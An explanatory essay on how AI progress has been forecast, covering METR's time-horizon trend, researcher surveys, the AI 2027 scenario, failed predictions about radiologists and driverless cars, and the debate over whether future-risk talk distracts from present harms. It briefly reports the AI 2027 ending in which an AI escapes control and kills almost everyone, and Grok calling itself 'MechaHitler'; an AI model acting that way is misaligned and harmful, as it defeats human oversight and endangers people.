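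AI has recently begun to contribute to its own development. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) describes a METR study in which four researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, which makes Claude. They concluded in November that AI development there was very roughly twice as fast as in previous years, mostly because of help from AI models. The blogger thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, gives the range of uncertainty as about 1.3 to 3 times. Anthropic redacted the most important evidence, saying it could help competitors, so outsiders can't check the conclusion.

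In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam cites a rival explanation from the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to account for much of the acceleration. If AI is speeding up its own development, each advance shortens the time to the next, and extrapolating from a constant doubling time underestimates future progress. If the cause is spending, the acceleration lasts only as long as investors can keep spending more.

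### Surveys and scenarios

Surveys are useful where there is nothing to measure. Relying on them means assuming that people who build AI have some skill at forecasting it, which is plausible but mostly untested, and that they understand the question in the same way. In a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers led by Katja Grace of AI Impacts, the combined forecast gave a 50% chance by 2047 that unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Other participants estimated when every occupation would become fully automatable, and their combined answer was 2116. A machine that could do every task could presumably do every job, so the 69-year gap reflects the wording of the questions more than expectations about AI. Etzioni's survey had a different weakness, because he asked about a date and treated the answers as if they were about danger.

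A dated scenario describes one possible future step by step. The best known is *AI 2027*, published in April 2025 by the AI Futures Project, which is led by Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher. In the scenario, a fictional company called OpenBrain builds AI that can program better than any person and uses it to speed up AI research until the company has superintelligence by the end of 2027. The story has two endings: in one, the company races a Chinese rival and the AI kills almost everyone, and in the other, the company slows down in time to keep control of the AI.

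A scenario shows how events might interact, for example how fear of a rival could lead a company to ignore a warning. It also commits its writers to dates that readers can check. But it depends on every step happening as described, which is easy to forget when the story is vivid. It is also not independent of the other methods. AI 2027 drew partly on METR's trend, so any error in that trend would carry over to the scenario.

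The forecast's dates have since changed. In November 2026, after METR's study of Anthropic, Kokotajlo wrote that the intelligence explosion would apparently happen "in 2027 after all". Mother Jones reports that even most people in AI safety think the extreme risks are more likely a few years away than a few months.

### Benchmark tasks and real work

METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), which introduced the time horizon, acknowledged that AI agents at the time could not reliably do even the work of a remote executive assistant. It was unclear how growth in the measured ability corresponded to real-world effects. METR's tasks have clear instructions and one definite goal, whereas an employee often has to find out what the goal is, ask colleagues for missing information, and notice when a plan has stopped making sense.

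Kwa and colleagues tested whether this matters by scoring their longer tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness", such as whether the situation changes while the agent works. Agents did worse on messier tasks than on less messy ones of the same length, but improved at a similar rate on both. They also tested agents on real repairs to METR's own software. Outside contractors took 5 to 18 times longer than the people who maintained the code, and the agents performed about as well as the contractors' times would predict. A one-day horizon therefore means roughly a day's work for a capable person new to the project, which an experienced employee might finish in an hour or so.

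AI companies have begun to publish figures for their own work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October the company's agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35% of those that would take four to eight hours. The agents succeeded at 79% of jobs involving monitoring a training run, but only 25% of those involving writing code for the systems that run finished models.

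Naam thinks such figures refute the famous charts. He estimates that agents succeed 80% of the time on real tasks that take about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, after raising the OpenAI figure to allow for ambiguous requests and faulty tools. Estimates based on benchmarks are 41 and 33 times longer, or about six and nine hours. METR's times come from people unfamiliar with the code, which explains part of the gap but probably not all of it.

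The trend could still be right despite this gap. If the horizon on real work were always 40 times shorter than on the benchmark, it would reach the same level 5.3 doublings later, or about 21 months with a four-month doubling time. Naam's more serious claim is that the gap is widening, because the 80% horizon at OpenAI grew far more slowly from June to October than the charts implied. OpenAI's own figures are less discouraging at lower success rates. In March its agents completed 23% of the two-to-four-hour tasks, and by October they completed a larger share of tasks twice as long. By that comparison, their horizon on real work more than doubled in seven months. Both findings can be true if agents are getting better at hard tasks while still making occasional mistakes on easy ones, which are the main obstacle for a firm that wants to leave an agent unsupervised.

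### "AI as Normal Technology"

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think extrapolating AI's abilities is mostly the wrong way to predict its effects. In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, they argued that the pace of those effects depends on how fast people and institutions adopt AI. They call AI "normal" because they think its effects will probably take decades to unfold and that people can influence them along the way. They don't mean that AI is unimportant, since electricity and the internet are normal technologies too.

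"AI as Normal Technology" distinguishes between the invention of a method, the products that companies build with it, and adoption, when people change how they work. Each happens at its own speed. The paper's main precedent is the electric motor. Factory owners at first replaced the steam engine with one large motor and gained little. The big improvement in productivity came decades later, after they had given each machine its own motor, rearranged the building around the flow of work and retrained the staff. Better motors alone would not have sped this up much.

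Adoption is slower still where mistakes are dangerous, and with good reason. Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of a program that many American hospitals used to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It looked accurate in the developer's tests but missed two-thirds of the cases when independent researchers checked it at one hospital. Hospitals that have learned from this will want their own evidence before they trust the next program.

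If they are right, the 86-fold gap matters much less than it seems, because a hospital or a court could not adopt either version of AI within five years. Slow adoption would also give regulators time to respond to harms as they appeared, which weakens the case for preparing early.

Critics reply that AI is spreading faster than electricity did. Using a chatbot doesn't require rebuilding a factory, and hundreds of millions of people already use one every week. Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish having used AI from relying on it. They cite an August 2024 survey, now two years old, in which about 40% of American adults had used generative AI, but it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. In October 2026, OpenAI's median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day at list prices, 62% more than in September. Few workplaces are likely to be keener on AI than a company that makes it, so this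 figure shows how far adoption can go when nothing holds it back, but it is a poor guide to adoption in other workplaces, such as hospitals.

A stronger reply is that AI companies can use AI to build better AI before anyone else adopts it. METR's study of Anthropic suggests that this is already happening, if the study's redacted evidence is sound. Capabilities could then grow quickly while the rest of the economy barely changed. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that research can speed up so easily, because many experiments need time and contact with the outside world. The weak results on judgement in METR's November tests fit their view, and Kapoor told MIT Technology Review that the results did not surprise him.

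In a joint essay in the magazine *Asterisk* in November 2025, Arvind Narayanan, Sayash Kapoor and the AI 2027 team agreed that AI would remain a normal technology until someone built a much stronger general intelligence, and that such a system would not be normal if it arrived soon. They still disagree, mainly about how likely that is in the next few years.

The pace of adoption also limits some harms much more than others. A biased hiring program can reject only people whose applications an employer runs through it, and mass unemployment would require thousands of firms to reorganise. But a criminal can use an AI agent to break into a hospital's computers whether or not the hospital has adopted AI. For harms of that kind, when AI first becomes capable enough matters more than when most institutions use it.

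## How past extrapolations turned out

People have predicted AI's progress for more than 70 years, and many of their forecasts are now old enough to check. Some are about what AI systems will be able to do, and others are about how companies, governments and the public will respond. A forecaster can be right about AI's capabilities and badly wrong about their social effects.

### Radiologists and driverless cars

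The most famous failed forecast came from Geoffrey Hinton, who said at a conference in Toronto in 2016 that people should stop training radiologists because it was "completely obvious" that deep learning would do better within five years. A doctor writing in The New Republic quotes him as adding that it might take ten. The radiologist Ameya Kawthalkar, in *Should I have become a radiologist?*, dates the remark to 24 November 2016, so the ten-year deadline fell in November 2026.

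Joshua Gans, an economist who was at the conference, separates Hinton's prediction from his advice. The prediction was about capability, and it may have come true for certain kinds of image. But Curtis Langlotz, who directs a centre for medical AI at Stanford, told Knowable Magazine that even a program more reliable on average than a skilled radiologist will make some mistakes that a person would not. Somebody therefore has to check its work.

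The advice also assumed that hospitals would need fewer radiologists, but they have hired more. The Mayo Clinic in Minnesota had 55% more radiologists in 2025 than in 2016, according to Radiology Business' *NY Times revisits Nobel Prize winner’s prediction AI will render radiologists obsolete*. One hospital could be unusual, but CNN's *This job has become the ultimate case study* reports that US government statisticians expect radiology employment to grow by 5% between 2024 and 2034, compared with 3% for all occupations. The average radiologist earned $571,000 in 2025 (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), so employers evidently still compete for them.

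Hinton has since admitted that he focused too narrowly on image analysis and was wrong about the speed of change. According to The Decoder, he still thinks he had the direction right, because AI is making radiologists more efficient and more accurate. But he had predicted a different outcome, and greater efficiency need not reduce employment. If scans become quicker to read, doctors may order more of them, and an ageing population needs more anyway. The forecast also did some harm. The doctor in The New Republic knows a few people who chose other careers because of such predictions.

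Forecasts of self-driving cars went wrong in a similar way. In 2019 Elon Musk, the head of Tesla, predicted more than a million driverless Tesla taxis on the road by the following year. Tesla first carried paying passengers in self-driving taxis in 2025, in one part of Austin, Texas, with an employee on board. Its competitor Waymo opened a taxi service with nobody at the wheel in 2020, but only in the suburbs of Phoenix, and took years to reach a handful of other cities. Predictions made in 2015 that a car would drive itself through a city by 2020 were therefore roughly right, but predictions that most drivers would soon be out of work were wrong.

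### Predictions of human-level AI

Some sceptics joke that human-level AI is always 20 years away. In *How We're Predicting AI* (2012), Armstrong and Sotala tested this on 95 dated predictions made since 1950. Of the predictions they classed as expert, 34% put human-level AI 16 to 25 years ahead, as did 39% of the rest. Fifteen predictions, most of them from before the AI winter, had already failed, and these had clustered around the same range. They concluded that experts had no visible advantage over non-experts.

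That conclusion rested on a spreadsheet error. AI Impacts' *Can AI researchers say anything useful about when strong AI will arrive?* explains that the column Armstrong and Sotala took to identify experts actually recorded how each prediction was justified. Several people, including I. J. Good, therefore counted as experts in one row and non-experts in another. Armstrong and Sotala agree that this was a mistake. When Armstrong sorted the predictions by profession, the groups did differ. More than half of the predictions from AGI researchers fell between 10 and 25 years ahead, compared with about a quarter of those from other AI researchers. The predictions still cluster, but less strongly.

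The 15 failed predictions are also weaker evidence of over-optimism than they look, because by 2012 only predictions of early dates could have been proved wrong. A prediction of 2050 could not yet have failed, however poor the reasoning behind it.

Armstrong and Sotala made two other points that don't depend on the spreadsheet. First, weather forecasters find out the next day whether it rained, but nobody has ever seen human-level AI arrive, so people who forecast it cannot learn from their mistakes. Second, progress that comes from "grind", or plenty of money and hard work, is fairly predictable, but progress that needs a new insight is not. Engineers fitted more transistors on a chip at a steady rate for decades, while no one could have said when a mathematician would prove a particular theorem. A forecast that extends a trend in computing power to human-level AI therefore needs an argument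 that no new insight is required.

### Benchmark forecasts

Forecasters get feedback on predictions about benchmarks that they don't get on predictions about human-level AI. In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, commissioned forecasts of the best scores on four benchmarks from professional forecasters, who competed for prize money on the platform Hypermind. One of the benchmarks was MATH, a set of competition problems from Steinhardt's own group. The best model at the time scored 6.9% on it, and the forecasters expected the best score to reach 12.7% by the end of June 2022 and just over 50% by June 2025. Steinhardt was surprised by how high the 2025 forecast was.

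Google published a score of 50.3% on 30 June 2022, the day the first forecasts came due. The forecasters had expected that level to take three years longer. They also underestimated progress on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exams in many subjects, and to a lesser extent on a test of video understanding. But they slightly overestimated progress on robustness, which was measured by how well models recognised images altered to fool them.

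The MATH forecast for June 2022 would have seemed far better if Google had published a day later, though the one for 2025 would still have been much too low. Steinhardt then published his own forecasts for June 2023, each with a range of possible scores, and both results fell well within those ranges.

A larger test, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, began in 2022 with 169 participants, who were either specialists or superforecasters (people with exceptional records in earlier forecasting tournaments). The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the 38 questions whose deadlines have since passed. On four measures of AI progress, superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and specialists 24.6%. The biggest surprise was AI's gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025,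 to which superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance.

They were too optimistic about some other technologies. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram by 2024, but it cost $7.50. They also expected machines to remove about 30 times as much carbon dioxide from the air as the machines actually did.

The institute compared individual forecasters with two simple formulas, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. The forecasters beat neither, partly because many questions concerned rare events or slowly changing quantities, which suit such formulas. Still, the result is a reason to prefer plain extrapolation to an expert's intuition when there is a measured trend.

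The same institute regularly surveys a panel of AI experts. In late 2025 it asked them to forecast the best score on LiveCodeBench Pro Hard, a set of very difficult programming problems. The median expert predicted 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed.

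A reader commented that this set had only 15 problems. GPT-5.2 had solved five, whereas a 14% success rate would have meant about two. A model with a true success rate of 14% would solve five or more about 5% of the time, so luck is an unlikely explanation, but the jump of "five years" amounts to three problems. The reader added that earlier models had solved three different problems between them, so GPT-5.2 added only two to the number AI could solve.

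Forecasters have done better over shorter periods. The table includes three results from a survey that asked people to predict the best scores at the end of 2025. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI trends, judged the median forecasts fairly close except on Cybench, a test of hacking skill.

| Benchmark | Forecast for | Median or combined forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition maths) | June 2022 | 12.7% | 50.3% |
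| MMLU (exam questions) | June 2022 | 57.1% | 68% |
| Cybench (hacking) | End of 2025 | 62% | 82% |
| FrontierMath (research-level maths) | End of 2025 | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | End of 2025 | 88% | 81% |
| LiveCodeBench Pro Hard (programming) | 2026 | 14% | At least 33% |

### Surveys of AI researchers

AI Impacts has asked published AI researchers four times when machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian report on the latest round, the combined answers implied a 50% chance by 2061 in the 2016 survey, 2059 in 2022, 2047 in 2023 and 2042 in 2024. The time until the 50% year fell from 45 years in the first survey to 18 in the latest.

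None of these dates has arrived, so the forecasts can't be checked yet, but their revisions give some evidence of accuracy. Forecasters who use evidence well should be about as likely to move a date later as earlier, so three moves in the same direction suggest that researchers had underestimated the pace of progress. However, the largest move, 12 years, came between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, when ChatGPT appeared, so the pattern may reflect one large surprise rather than three separate errors.

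The sample is another weakness. About 10% of the researchers invited in 2024 replied, and the survey probably under-represents staff at the leading AI companies, who publish less than they used to. The wording problem from the 2023 survey also remains. The 2024 respondents put the full automation of every occupation at 2098, 56 years after they expect machines to be able to do every task.

Some of the surveys' forecasts can be checked soon. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports that researchers surveyed in 2023 gave AI at least a 50% chance of being able to do each of these tasks by 2028: build a payment-processing website from scratch, and write a song indistinguishable from a popular musician's new one. These forecasts will be a fairer test of the researchers' judgement than ones about the 2040s.

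Other forecasters have moved in the opposite direction. From 2025 to 2026, the expected dates for general AI moved later on Metaculus, a website that combines the public's predictions. Daniel Kokotajlo and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project also moved their forecasts later during 2025, but Kokotajlo moved his earlier again in spring 2026. A plan that depends on a particular date is risky when forecasts move back and forth within two years.

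### "What 2026 Looks Like"

Kokotajlo's reputation as a forecaster comes mainly from "What 2026 Looks Like", an essay he wrote in August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT was released. It tells a story about each year from 2022 to 2026. Collier (2026) went through the essay with him early in 2026, in *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*. The table gives the main items.

| Year in the essay | Forecast | Kind | Outcome |
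|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Models cost over $100 million to train and earn it back | Social effect | Right |
| 2024 | The United States and China clash over chip restrictions | Social effect | Right, but it happened in 2022 |
| 2024 | The chip shortage eases | Social effect | Wrong: the shortage grew worse and new factories were late |
| 2024–2026 | AI propaganda surges, and political groups retreat to separate online systems | Social effect | Mostly wrong |
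| 2025 | Developers gain more from running models longer, in teams, than from making them bigger | Capability | Right |
| 2025 | Agents browse the web and work on computers for long periods | Capability | Right, but developers trained them on code and maths rather than games |
| 2026 | AI assistants arrive in earnest | Social effect | Right |
| 2026 | Hundreds of millions of people talk to chatbots regularly | Social effect | Right, or too low |
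| 2026 | AI has not yet raised economic growth | Social effect | Too cautious, in Kokotajlo's opinion |

He was most accurate about the order in which capabilities would appear. He started from a program that predicts text and kept asking what developers would obviously try next. They could train it to hold a conversation, then to write notes to itself while working on a problem, then to use tools and hand parts of the job to other copies of itself. He credits luck for also getting the years right.

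Kokotajlo's misses have more to do with people. He expected politically active technology companies to use AI to steer public debate, and their opponents to build a separate internet. He thinks such meddling instead became less popular and some companies changed sides. He also expected chip factories to open sooner than they did. Collier suggested that people who expect rapid AI progress tend to underestimate how long things take in the physical world. Kokotajlo called this a myth and said he had, if anything, underestimated how far AI would spread. He had also predicted no self-driving cars, which was too pessimistic if he meant none at all.

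In 2025 a reader checked 35 of the essay's claims about 2022 to 2024. The reader judged seven of the nine claims about 2022 completely correct, five of the ten about 2023, and seven of the 16 about 2024. The share judged completely correct fell from 78% to 44% in two years, and most of the claims about 2025 and 2026 depend on the earlier ones. This is still a strong record for such a detailed story.

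### "AI 2027"

The same method produced *AI 2027*, and in early 2026 its forecasters graded their predictions for 2025. They scored each numerical prediction for pace, so a change that took a year instead of the expected six months scored 50%. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) reported an overall pace of about 65%, which the forecasters later raised to about 75%.

The forecasters erred in both directions. They predicted that the top score on the programming benchmark SWE-bench Verified would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the best model reached 74.5%. OpenAI's annual revenue was about $20 billion, slightly above the forecast of $18 billion, but the company reached a $500 billion valuation four months late. When one of the forecasters commented on the blog Second Thoughts a few months later, revenue was further ahead of the forecast and the valuation had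 caught up.

AI 2027 described 2025 mostly accurately, in its writers' own judgment. For example, it predicted that agents would be impressive in demonstrations but unreliable in use. However, it imagined a leading company three to nine months ahead of its rivals, and its writers later put the real lead at no more than two months. This difference matters for the rest of the scenario because a company with a small lead has less time to slow down for safety.

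At 65% of the predicted pace, progress from fully automated programming to superintelligence would run from late 2027 to mid-2029, instead of taking place within 2027. But the scenario's predictions for 2025 were its least extraordinary. Agents that order food and write code were a small advance on existing products, and an AI that takes over AI research would be a larger one, so accuracy about 2025 only weakly supports the later predictions. Kokotajlo says that the later part of the scenario requires more technological transitions than his 2021 essay did.

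### Selection and self-grading

Famous forecasts are a biased sample. If 200 people each wrote a story about the next five years, and each had a 1% chance of being strikingly accurate by luck, the chance of at least one success would be 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 87%. People would share that story and forget the other 199. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, by one of Kokotajlo's co-authors, says that Kokotajlo "got it all right" in 2021, then lists exceptions. Kokotajlo's success was probably not luck alone, since he gave reasons that turned out to be sound, but nobody knows how many equally well-reasoned essays failed.

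The forecasts people remember are also skewed towards spectacular mistakes. Hinton's remark is famous because he was eminent, confident and wrong, and a cautious forecast that AI would slowly help radiologists would not have made headlines. AI Impacts' *Accuracy of AI Predictions* identifies two biases towards early dates in predictions of human-level AI: optimists are more likely to become AI experts, and optimistic predictions are more likely to be published. Tournaments avoid much of this selection because the organisers keep everyone's answers, so the Hypermind and Forecasting Research Institute results deserve more weight than any single essay.

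Forecasters who grade themselves have to make choices that change the result. Seven of the 15 numerical predictions in *AI 2027* concerned computing power. Averaging all 15 equally puts progress at 75% of the predicted pace, and the median is 84%, but the team first grouped the predictions by subject, which gives between 58% and 66% and made their forecast look worse. Their choice of baseline for growth in the time horizon helped them. Growth was on schedule, at 104%, against the trajectory they say they intended, but at 66% against the graph they had published, which contained an error. The published graph is the fairer standard because it was the only one readers had in 2025.

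Vague wording gives a grader even more freedom. Kokotajlo admits that his forecast about chip factories was not numerical enough to judge. He counts the propaganda forecast as a miss, but thinks AI propaganda may be as influential as he predicted without anyone having noticed. *AI 2027* predicted that chatbots would cause no more incidents as extreme as those of 2023 and 2024 unless users provoked them. In July 2025 xAI's chatbot Grok called itself "MechaHitler". The forecasters could not decide how much this counted against the prediction, because users had prompted some of the behaviour.

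### Claims that have held up at five years

Few forecasts have been tested over a full five years, and most of the tournament questions covered only two or three. On this limited record, forecasters have done best when they predicted the direction of capability from a method that already worked. Kokotajlo foresaw chatbots and then agents. Even Hinton was right that deep learning would become useful for reading scans.

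Forecasts of how good AI would be by a given date have done worse. Most of those made in 2021 and 2022 underestimated progress, some by several years, while some of those for 2025 were too high and others too low. A planner who used them would have needed to allow for a wide range of outcomes and update often. METR's trend, published in 2025, is too recent to have been tested over five to ten years.

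Social effects have been even harder to predict, and the errors have gone in different directions, so a planner can't simply correct for them. Forecasters underestimated revenue, the number of radiologists and perhaps the number of users, but overestimated propaganda. One possible pattern is that people quickly adopt whatever they can open in a browser, while anything that requires a factory, a fleet of cars or a reorganised hospital arrives late. This fits most of these cases, but such patterns are easy to find afterwards, and Kokotajlo rejects a version of this one.

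A good record over a few years also doesn't show whose view of the distant future to trust. Among participants in the 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute found practically no correlation between accuracy on the questions resolved so far and the probability they gave to human extinction. The most accurate forecasters disagreed about that probability as much as everyone else did.

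## The argument that future risks distract from present harms

An accurate forecast can still do harm if it draws attention away from people who need help now. Since 2016, critics have argued that talk of superintelligence and extinction has this effect. Nordmann made a similar complaint about nanotechnology when he called ethical concern a scarce resource. Critics of the AI forecasts add that the people who lose out are often those society already treats worst.

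### The premises

Most people who make the distraction argument do so in a sentence or two. Written out in full, it has four premises:

1. Attention, money and lawmakers' time are limited.
2. Dramatic future risks win a large share of them.
3. Present harms therefore receive less than they otherwise would.
4. Present harms are more certain than future ones, and they fall mainly on people with little power to demand help.

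The conclusion is that talk of future risk does damage, whatever the intentions behind it.

Attention is limited, and there is some reason to think that dramatic risks attract it. The bioethicist Nancy Jecker and colleagues argued this in the *Journal of Medical Ethics* in 2024. University of Washington's *Sky-is-falling scenarios distract from risks AI poses today* reports her view that news outlets in search of clicks are tempted to emphasise distant disaster. BMJ's *Beyond the robot apocalypse* (2024), a post on the same theme, says the danger of such catastrophe talk is that "it sells too well".

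But it doesn't follow that present harms get less attention. A newspaper might print 100 stories a week, four of them about AI and all four about present harms. After a famous scientist warns of extinction, it might print 12 stories about AI, six about extinction and six about present harms. Present harms would fall from all of the AI coverage to half of it, but the number of stories about them would rise from four to six, because the extra space came from other subjects. The argument holds only if present harms get less attention than they would have had without the warning, which is harder to show than a falling share.

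It also needs a comparison of benefits. Suppose that a fraction *d* of the time people spend on future risks would otherwise have gone to present harms, and the rest to something unimportant. If an hour of work on present harms does an amount of good *P*, and an hour on future risks does an amount *F*, attention to future risks does damage on balance when

*d* × *P* > *F*.

Suppose an hour spent on present harms does three times as much good as an hour spent on future risks. If half the time spent on future risks would otherwise have gone to present harms, the loss is 1.5 times the gain, and the critics are right. If only a fifth would have, the loss is 0.6 times the gain, and they are wrong, even though present harms are still the better use of an hour. The critics therefore need some evidence that future risks divert time from present harms, as well as an argument that present harms deserve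 priority.

The premise about certainty and power is a reason to think *P* is large. We already know that face recognition can put an innocent person in jail. The Boston Globe describes the case of Randal Quran Reid of Atlanta, who was falsely matched, accused of stealing purses in a state he had never visited, and jailed for nearly a week. People in his position also have little power to regain attention once they lose it. Jecker observes that most people in the technology industry don't have to worry that a biased program will refuse them a loan or parole.

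### Four things that could be diverted

Critics do not always mean the same thing by distraction. They have claimed that talk of future risk diverts at least four things:

- Public concern: people worry less about biased software because they have heard about extinction. Jecker and her colleagues make this claim.
- Research money and talent: funders and students choose AI safety over AI ethics. AlgorithmWatch, a European organisation that studies automated decisions, takes long-term risks seriously, but in AlgorithmWatch's *Engaging with Long term AI Risk Narratives* (2025) it objects that longtermism and effective altruism "receive outsized resources".
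- Lawmaking: legislators prepare for future systems instead of regulating current ones. Sarah Myers West, managing director of the AI Now Institute, says that a focus on systems yet to arrive "puts intervention way off on the horizon".
- Standing to define the problem: journalists and ministers treat one group as the authorities on what is wrong with AI, and other people's complaints begin to look minor.

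Some of these four resources are scarcer than others. A person can worry about two dangers at once, but a foundation cannot spend the same grant twice. A legislature has little time for debate, though a single law can deal with several problems. Standing is limited partly because a hearing has only so many seats, but it also depends on whose description of the problem other people adopt. Evidence about one resource is therefore weak evidence about the others. For example, experimenters have since tested the claim about public concern, but their results cannot show where foundations send their money.

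### Crawford and Calo, 2016

Kate Crawford, then a researcher at Microsoft, published the best-known early statement of this argument in the *New York Times* in June 2016. In "Artificial Intelligence's White Guy Problem", she wrote that warnings from Elon Musk and Nick Bostrom had attracted millions of dollars and led to many conferences. She called this "hand-wringing" a distraction from the discrimination that engineers were building into machine-learning systems.

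Crawford was writing about social standing as well as money, as her title suggested. The affluent white men who dominated the debate might see a superintelligent "apex predator" as the biggest risk, but for people who already faced bias, she wrote, "the threats are here". Undark's *When Artificial Intelligence Gets Too Clever by Half* (2017), which quotes these lines, grants that such criticisms may be valid but says they miss what worried Bostrom. A machine that killed everyone would kill marginalised people too. Crawford's point explains why some people notice one danger before another, but it has no bearing on whether the other danger exists.

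That October, Crawford made the case at greater length in the journal *Nature* with Ryan Calo, a law professor. They had helped to organise four White House workshops on AI that summer, and left thinking that hospitals and courts were adopting AI systems without any agreed methods for assessing the lasting effects on the people involved.

Crawford and Calo criticised three common responses to such concerns. Companies followed the rules and fixed embarrassing errors after the press found them. Designers consulted users about their values, but usually assumed that the system would go ahead. Public debate focused on thought experiments such as the robot apocalypse and the trolley problem, in which a person can redirect a runaway trolley from a track with five workers to a track with one. Commentators had applied the trolley problem to driverless cars, but Crawford and Calo thought it gave little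 help with larger questions, such as whether to invest in driverless cars or in public transport.

In their alternative, "social-systems analysis", researchers from many disciplines would study an AI system together with the institution that uses it. In one of their examples, a program learned from hospital records to predict which pneumonia patients would develop complications. It worked well in general, but it recommended sending patients with asthma home, although they are at high risk. The hospital had always sent these patients straight to intensive care, so its records seldom showed them needing further care, and the program treated this result of good treatment as a sign of low risk. Someone who knew the hospital's rules could have found the error, which the program's overall accuracy would probably not have revealed.

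This is a strong argument for funding a neglected kind of research, and Crawford and Calo asked governments, foundations and companies for much more of it. They gave less support to the claim that fears about the future caused the neglect. They said hypothetical cases had dominated public debate, but didn't show that any researcher or grant had moved from present harms to future risks. They also complained that companies could try out AI on the public without sustained research on "medium- or even near-term effects". They objected more to the narrow range of questions being asked than to looking ahead, and a study of how hospitals will use AI in five years would fit their programme well.

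### The reply to the pause letter

On 28 March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling for a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4. The letter cited the 2021 paper on language models known as "Stochastic Parrots", which had led to Timnit Gebru's departure from Google. Three days later Gebru and her co-authors replied in a statement on the website of DAIR, the institute she had founded (DAIR, 2023).

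They agreed with some of the recommendations, such as marking synthetic images and text so people can recognise them. But they objected that the letter did not address three harms already under way: the exploitation of workers and theft of data, the spread of synthetic media, and the concentration of power. They wanted a law requiring companies to document and disclose their training data and model designs.

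One argument in their reply does not depend on attention being scarce. Phrases like "powerful digital minds", they wrote, make people trust a chatbot too much and make the software seem responsible for what it produces, which shifts responsibility away from the company that built it. If they are right, *F* in the formula above would be negative, and such talk would do harm even if it took no time from anything else (*d* = 0). However, this is an objection to a way of describing AI. A researcher can warn that a company's agent might disable a power grid without suggesting that the agent has a mind or that the company is blameless.

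The reply agreed that tech leaders should not make these decisions, but said that academics who depend on Silicon Valley for money should not make them either. It called for a say for immigrants whom governments monitor at "digital border walls", workers traumatised by filtering a model's output, artists whose work companies had taken, and gig workers. Margaret Mitchell, who co-wrote the paper, said in Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* that ignoring active harms "is a privilege that some of us don't have".

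### *Nature*, Hanna and Bender

By May 2023 the argument was common in universities. Mittelstadt and Wachter (2023), of the Oxford Internet Institute, responded to Geoffrey Hinton's warnings by pointing out that experts had described present risks for years. They asked people to recognise when "sci-fi is dressed up as science".

In June, *Nature* made the argument in an editorial headed "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". Its editors, whom Price quotes, called existential-risk narratives "fearmongering" and contrasted them with "serious discussion about actual risks". Price asked why people should not care about both. Under his "big bang, low bar" principle, anyone who wants to set the risk aside needs very strong evidence, and he doubted that *Nature*'s editors had it. This answers the charge of fearmongering well, but it answers the headline less completely,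 because an editor could accept that a risk deserves investigation and still think it receives too much of the discussion.

Alex Hanna, DAIR's research director, and the linguist Emily Bender concentrated on lawmaking. Scientific American's *AI Causes Real Harm. Let’s Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*, their essay of August 2023, appeared in print the following February as "Theoretical AI Harms Are a Distraction". They described how the diversion was supposed to work:

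1. Company laboratories publish reports that exaggerate what their models can do.
2. Outsiders cannot check the reports, because the companies keep the training data secret.
3. People who fear extinction cite the reports as evidence.
4. Policymakers turn to imaginary scenarios and accept weak promises about present products.

For the first two steps, Hanna and Bender pointed to a 155-page Microsoft paper that claimed to find "sparks" of general intelligence in GPT-4, and to OpenAI's technical reports on the model. For the last, they cited the voluntary commitments that AI executives made to President Biden in the summer of 2023, which they called toothless. They took the commitments' reference to "the most significant sources of AI risks" as a hint at apocalypse. Meanwhile, they wrote, programs that manage workers were helping employers underpay them.

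Naming the steps makes the claim easier to check, but the last step is the most doubtful. To show diversion, Hanna and Bender would have needed to identify a rule on present harms that officials had planned and then dropped. Voluntary commitments might have been all that the White House could get.

Part of their argument has also held up poorly. They denied that language models could reason at all, but within two years AI had reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Their complaint about secrecy has held up better, since Anthropic redacted the most important evidence from METR's study of its research in 2026.

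### The "TESCREAL bundle"

Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres went further in 2024 and asked why anyone was trying to build artificial general intelligence. They coined the acronym TESCREAL for seven overlapping movements: transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Followers of several of these hope technology will transform human beings or let them settle in space.

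DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle* summarises Gebru and Torres's paper, in which they argue that the values behind the pursuit of AGI descend from the twentieth-century British and American eugenics movement, whose members wanted to improve humanity by controlling who had children. Gebru and Torres say that eugenicists' discriminatory attitudes remain widespread among people who build AGI, and that the systems these people build harm marginalised groups and centralise power. They also say that the language of "safety" and "benefiting humanity" helps the builders avoid accountability.

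On this account, the people who promise utopia and the people who fear extinction belong to the same tradition, so a public debate between them leaves everyone else out. This is the strongest form of the claim about standing because it doesn't depend on counting headlines. The whole discussion could double in size and one small group could still set its terms.

The history is relevant to who should decide what "benefiting humanity" means, but it can't show that the danger is unreal. People can inherit a belief from a disreputable source and still be right. The account also doesn't fit everyone who is worried. Hinton and Yoshua Bengio came to their fears after long careers in ordinary computer science.

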